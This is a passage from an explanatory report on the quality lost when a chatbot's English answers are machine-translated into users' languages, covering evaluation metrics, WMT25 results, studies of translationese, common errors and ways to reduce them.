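Translation errors could also make a harmless question look harmful. The Swahili verb *kupiga* means "to hit", but *kupiga picha* means "to take a photo". A poor translator could turn a parent's question about how to photograph a child into one about how to hit a child. The model would refuse, and the parent would not know why. A provider could send the original question to the model whenever it refuses the translation, but this would also let attackers' untranslated prompts reach the model.

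## What is lost when the answer is translated back?

The full English pipeline ends by translating the model's English answer into the user's language, a step that check-only translation avoids. Even a correct English answer can reach the user with wrong verb forms, an odd tone or a changed instruction. This second translation is probably harder than the first, because the translator has to write well in a language it has seen little of. A safety filter can use a clumsy translation if the harm is still clear, but the user has to rely on the whole answer.

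### How researchers measure the loss

Researchers often score translations into low-resource languages with chrF, which counts the short sequences of characters that a translation shares with a human reference:

chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

P is the share of the translation's character sequences that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation. Both are averaged over sequence lengths of one to six characters. β is usually 2, which gives R more weight than P. A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and pairs of words.

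BLEU gives a word no credit if its prefix is wrong, while chrF gives partial credit. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of tokenizers, therefore describes chrF as suitable for languages in which words take many forms. But chrF can give too much credit. Against the reference "Watoto wanacheza nje" (the children are playing outside), the ungrammatical "Watoto anacheza nje" scores 77, and "Watoto hawachezi nje", which means the children are not playing outside, still scores 45.

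A translation can score points even when it is in the wrong language. *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT* (2026) describes a translator for Limbum, a language of Cameroon, whose output seemed to be influenced by Swahili. The output shared some characters with real Limbum but was useless as a translation.

COMET is a model trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate a translation. Unlike the related model CometKiwi, it usually uses a reference translation as well as the source text and the translation being rated. It can give a high score to a good translation whose wording differs from the reference.

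The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has a competition where many systems translate the same texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used only chrF++ in the automatic ranking for Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages with the fewest resources. They left out COMET and similar metrics because nobody had established that these were reliable for those languages.

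Developers can also train a translator to score well on the metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained partly with a version of COMET and ranked first on the automatic metrics for every language pair but one. It ranked first for Egyptian Arabic, but human raters gave those translations 3.2 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues found that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and metrics that don't take the expected language as an input will probably miss this. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, reports that xCOMET, a newer metric related to COMET, no longer matches human judgement well.

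Human raters at WMT mostly used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. For two language pairs they used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters also label the type of each error and a formula turns the errors into a score.

Human ratings also miss some things. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that the rating methods ESA and MQM both give heavy weight to accuracy, and that rankings of the same systems change with the method used. A human translation ranked first under the paper's own method, while the system Dubformer ranked first under ESA.

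Raters may also favour literal translations. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that crowd workers rating German-to-English translations preferred literal machine versions to freer human ones. Such ratings probably understate how unnatural a translated answer sounds.

### Results for translation out of English

The table shows average ESA scores from WMT25 for translations from English. Online-B is one of three public translation services that the organizers tested without naming them.

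| Into | Best system | Human translation | Online-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 | – |
| Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 | – |
| Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 | 60.2 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | 51.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 | 1.7 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 | 67.2 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 | – |

Kocmi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across languages because the raters and systems differ, so the comparisons within each row are more reliable. The best system beat the human translation in Chinese, Czech, Serbian and Bhojpuri, but trailed it by about four points in Estonian and ten in Icelandic, both of which have much less text on the web than Chinese.

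Bhojpuri has little text online but is closely related to Hindi, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro translated into it so well. Maasai has no close relative with plenty of text, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. But the Maasai scores are hard to interpret, because the professional human translation also scored under 10 and the raters' scores for the same passages barely agreed (a correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for Bhojpuri). Either the reference translation was poor or the raters used the scale in very different ways.

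The choice of translator mattered much more in some languages than in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Online-B by 19 points in Estonian, 26 in Icelandic and 28 in Bhojpuri, but by less than four in Serbian. Online-B's score in Egyptian Arabic is probably due more to using the wrong variety of Arabic than to producing nonsense. A provider that uses a familiar translation service could therefore give its Icelandic users much worse answers than its Serbian users.

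This test used news, fiction, social media posts and speech transcripts, not chat answers. The models are more than a year old, and the test doesn't include Swahili or Zulu.

### The same languages in the opposite direction

WMT25 did not test translation into English, so its ratings can't show how much harder it is to translate the answer back. *LingBench++* (2025) scored translation in both directions with chrF. Scores into English stayed fairly high even for languages with few resources, while scores out of English were lower on average and fell further for languages with fewer resources. The result comes from a single run, which the paper calls preliminary.

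Some of that gap comes from chrF itself. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 averaged 60.0 when translating into English from many languages, 50.1 into Italian and 44.7 into Arabic. Italian and Arabic both have plenty of text, so the 10 to 15 point differences probably reflect spelling and word structure as well as quality. The paper also gives the example of Chinese, where each character carries more information, so a single differing character lowers the score more.

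Translation systems also support fewer languages as output than as input. *Omnilingual MT* reports that one of its two types of system, OMT-NLLB, does not officially support writing some of the lower-resource languages in the paper's tests. A pipeline built on it might read a request in such a language but be unable to answer in it. The other type, based on Llama, was better at writing low-resource languages, while OMT-NLLB was better at high- and mid-resource ones.

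Round-trip tests avoid the problem of comparing scores across target languages because they score the text after it is translated back into English. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged an MQM score of 91.0 through high-resource languages, 89.9 through medium-resource ones and 75.4 through low-resource African and South American ones. The next-best model scored 43.7 in the low-resource group. Since both directions contribute errors, Gemini's translations out of English must have kept much of the meaning. The test is a weaker measure of how well the intermediate translation reads, because a stilted Yoruba sentence that follows the English word for word may be the easiest one to turn back into English.

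### Translated answers and directly written ones

No published study seems to have asked native speakers to choose between a model's translated answer and one the same model wrote directly in their language. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Translationese means the traces that translation leaves in a text, such as wording that follows the source language too closely.

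Valentini and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B continue speeches from the European Parliament in German, Spanish and Greek, and write openings of Wikipedia articles in Pashto, a low-resource language. Each model wrote one version directly in the target language and another in English, which Google Translate then translated into that language. The researchers used a classifier trained only on human-written and human-translated texts to test whether each result looked translated.

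Answers that a model writes directly can also look translated. The classifier flagged 60.2% of Gemini's directly written German texts and 37.6% of Llama's. In Spanish it flagged 56.6% and 34.7%. This may be because the models work partly in English internally or because they learned from translated web pages. The models' direct writing looked less translated in Greek and Pashto, although the classifier was less accurate in Pashto (87.5%, against more than 99% in the other languages) and some of the "native" Pashto Wikipedia articles may have been translations.

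Translating an English draft didn't always make the text look more translated. Llama's Spanish looked less translated when Google produced it from an English draft than when Llama wrote it directly. The researchers link this to unusually few articles, such as *el* and *la*, in the text.

Native speakers also labelled 60 sentences in German and 60 in Spanish as translated or not. Among sentences written directly in German, they marked none of Gemini's and 37.5% of Llama's as translated. For Spanish, the rate was 28.6% for each model. Each rate rests on only about seven sentences, because the 60 were spread over nine types of text. A rate of 28.6% fits two sentences out of seven, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The annotators were among the paper's authors, and they saw each sentence alone. The paper doesn't report their verdicts on the answers written in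 English and then translated, so it gives no preference rate between the two methods.

*MEDAL* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots, compares dialogues written directly in a language with dialogues translated from English, but uses a model as the judge. Two open models, Aya Expanse 32B and Gemma 3 27B, wrote dialogues in each target language and in English, and GPT-4.1 translated the English ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each pair twice, and a version won only if it came out ahead both times. The directly written dialogues won on naturalness and cultural fit in most languages, but in Spanish the translated ones were often about as good.

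This result makes sense for languages that the main model writes well. It may reverse for languages that the model writes badly and a dedicated translator writes better. Liu and colleagues' test on real user requests, in which translation helped Llama-2 in every language, is consistent with this. But its scores measured overall quality, so better reasoning could have outweighed awkward wording.

### What typically goes wrong

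The most common fault is probably phrasing that is correct but follows English. "Wash your hands" might become *Lava tus manos* in Spanish, which keeps the English "your", where most speakers would say *Lávate las manos*. Valentini and colleagues found similar traces in common words. Frequent use of *auch* ("also") was one of the strongest signs that a German text was not a translation, while *äußerst* ("extremely") suggested that it was. Most readers would not notice one such word, but many on the same page make the text sound foreign.

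In an extra WMT25 analysis, one researcher reread 40 documents in nine Serbian versions and marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept the meaning and sounded completely natural. These passages made up about 4% of the words in the human translation, about 3.5% in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and around 1% or less in Claude 4's and GPT-4.1's. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the highest share at 5.7%, but it also made many grammatical errors. A score based on errors would reflect those mistakes but miss the natural rephrasing.

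Translating a prompt into English can remove formality and gender before the answer is written. A German user who writes *Können Sie mir helfen?* uses the polite form of "you", but the English is just "Can you help me?", so the translated answer may address the user as *du*. A Spanish speaker who writes *Estoy cansada* shows that she is a woman, but "I'm tired" drops this, and the answer may come back with the masculine *cansado*. Even a perfect translator couldn't recover these details from the English alone. Kocmi and colleagues also report that the best systems still have trouble with gender and agreement in some language pairs.

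The same term can be translated differently in different parts of an answer. Spanish has two common words for a computer file, *archivo* and *fichero*. If instructions use one in the first step and the other in the fourth, a reader could think there are two files.

A translator corrupts names, code and formatting when it treats them as ordinary text. A line of Python that begins with "if" stops working if the translator changes that word to *si*, and it may translate the company name Apple as the word for the fruit. Some failures affect the whole answer. In WMT25, several systems mixed Hindi into their Marathi or wrote Kannada partly in the Hindi script. Llama 3.1 8B wrote almost all its Serbian in Latin letters although the task required Cyrillic, and a few models copied long stretches of the English source.

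### Why long answers suffer more

Longer answers leave more room for translation errors. Across all human-rated WMT25 systems, the average passage of about 110 words contained 1.7 major errors in Icelandic and 0.4 in Chinese. At those rates, a 375-word answer would contain almost six major errors in Icelandic and more than one in Chinese. The best systems presumably made fewer, but one wrong dose or missing "not" can spoil an otherwise good answer.

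A translator that works one sentence at a time can also easily break the links between sentences in a long answer. "Keep it in a cool place" becomes *Iweke mahali pa baridi* in Swahili if "it" is medicine (*dawa*) and *Kiweke mahali pa baridi* if it is a pill (*kidonge*). The English sentence alone doesn't show which verb form is correct.

Translating the whole answer at once keeps the context, but smaller models often can't do it. Kocmi and colleagues asked language models to translate whole documents while keeping the paragraph breaks, and split the text into paragraphs when a model failed. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the data as whole documents, Claude 4 68% and Llama 3.1 8B 27%.

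The evidence that length itself lowers quality is weaker than these mechanisms suggest. Fiction had by far the longest documents in the English test, and the best systems got their highest scores on it in most languages. But the organizers selected the hardest texts for every type except fiction, and raters scored one passage at a time, so they were unlikely to notice if a word was translated one way in the first paragraph and another way in the ninth.

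### Ways to limit the loss

The evidence best supports choosing the translator separately for each language, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and a public service scored 26 points apart in Icelandic. Correcting the draft translation may also help. Erlendur, a system built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with automatic correction of its drafts, scored 68.3 in Icelandic, while the newer Claude 4 with a generic prompt scored 47.8. Erlendur also uses other techniques, so correction may account for only part of the difference.

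A provider can also give the translator the user's original message and the whole English answer, so that it can match the politeness and gender of the request and translate each term consistently. A glossary would set the translations of the most important terms in advance. These measures follow from the causes of the errors, but none of the studies here measured their effect on chat answers. In its task description, WMT (2026) said it was considering tests of formal and informal voice, glossaries, and formats such as JSON and HTML.

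Code and names need protection before translation. The pipeline can replace each code block, web link and product name with a placeholder, translate the rest, and put the originals back. It can then check automatically that no placeholder, number or paragraph break was lost. This should prevent nearly all broken code, but in languages that inflect names, a name put back without the right ending can be ungrammatical. A language detector can catch an answer in the wrong language, although the one Kocmi and colleagues used often mistook Serbian in Latin letters for Croatian or Bosnian.

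The pipeline can check the translated answer by translating it back into English and comparing it with the original English answer. This takes one more translation and would catch a dropped "not" or a changed number, but not stilted phrasing.

Showing the English answer beside the translation lets a bilingual user check a doubtful sentence. It doesn't help people who can't read English, and it gives an attacker who can read English a clean copy of any harmful answer that got through. No study here tested this design, and the nearest evidence concerns single terms. *Science Across Languages* (2025) used a language model to translate scientific papers and showed some of their authors two versions, one with every term translated and one with some technical terms kept in English. Speakers of languages with many English loanwords, such as Korean, tended to prefer the English terms, while speakers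 of languages with fewer, such as French, did not. One participant suggested putting the English term in brackets after the translated one, which may suit drug names and software menus better than a full English copy.

Check-only translation avoids this loss. The *MEDAL* result suggests that users would find untranslated answers more natural in most of the languages it tested. But the answer is only as fluent as the main model is in the user's language, and the provider gives up the protection that small models in particular gained from answering in English.
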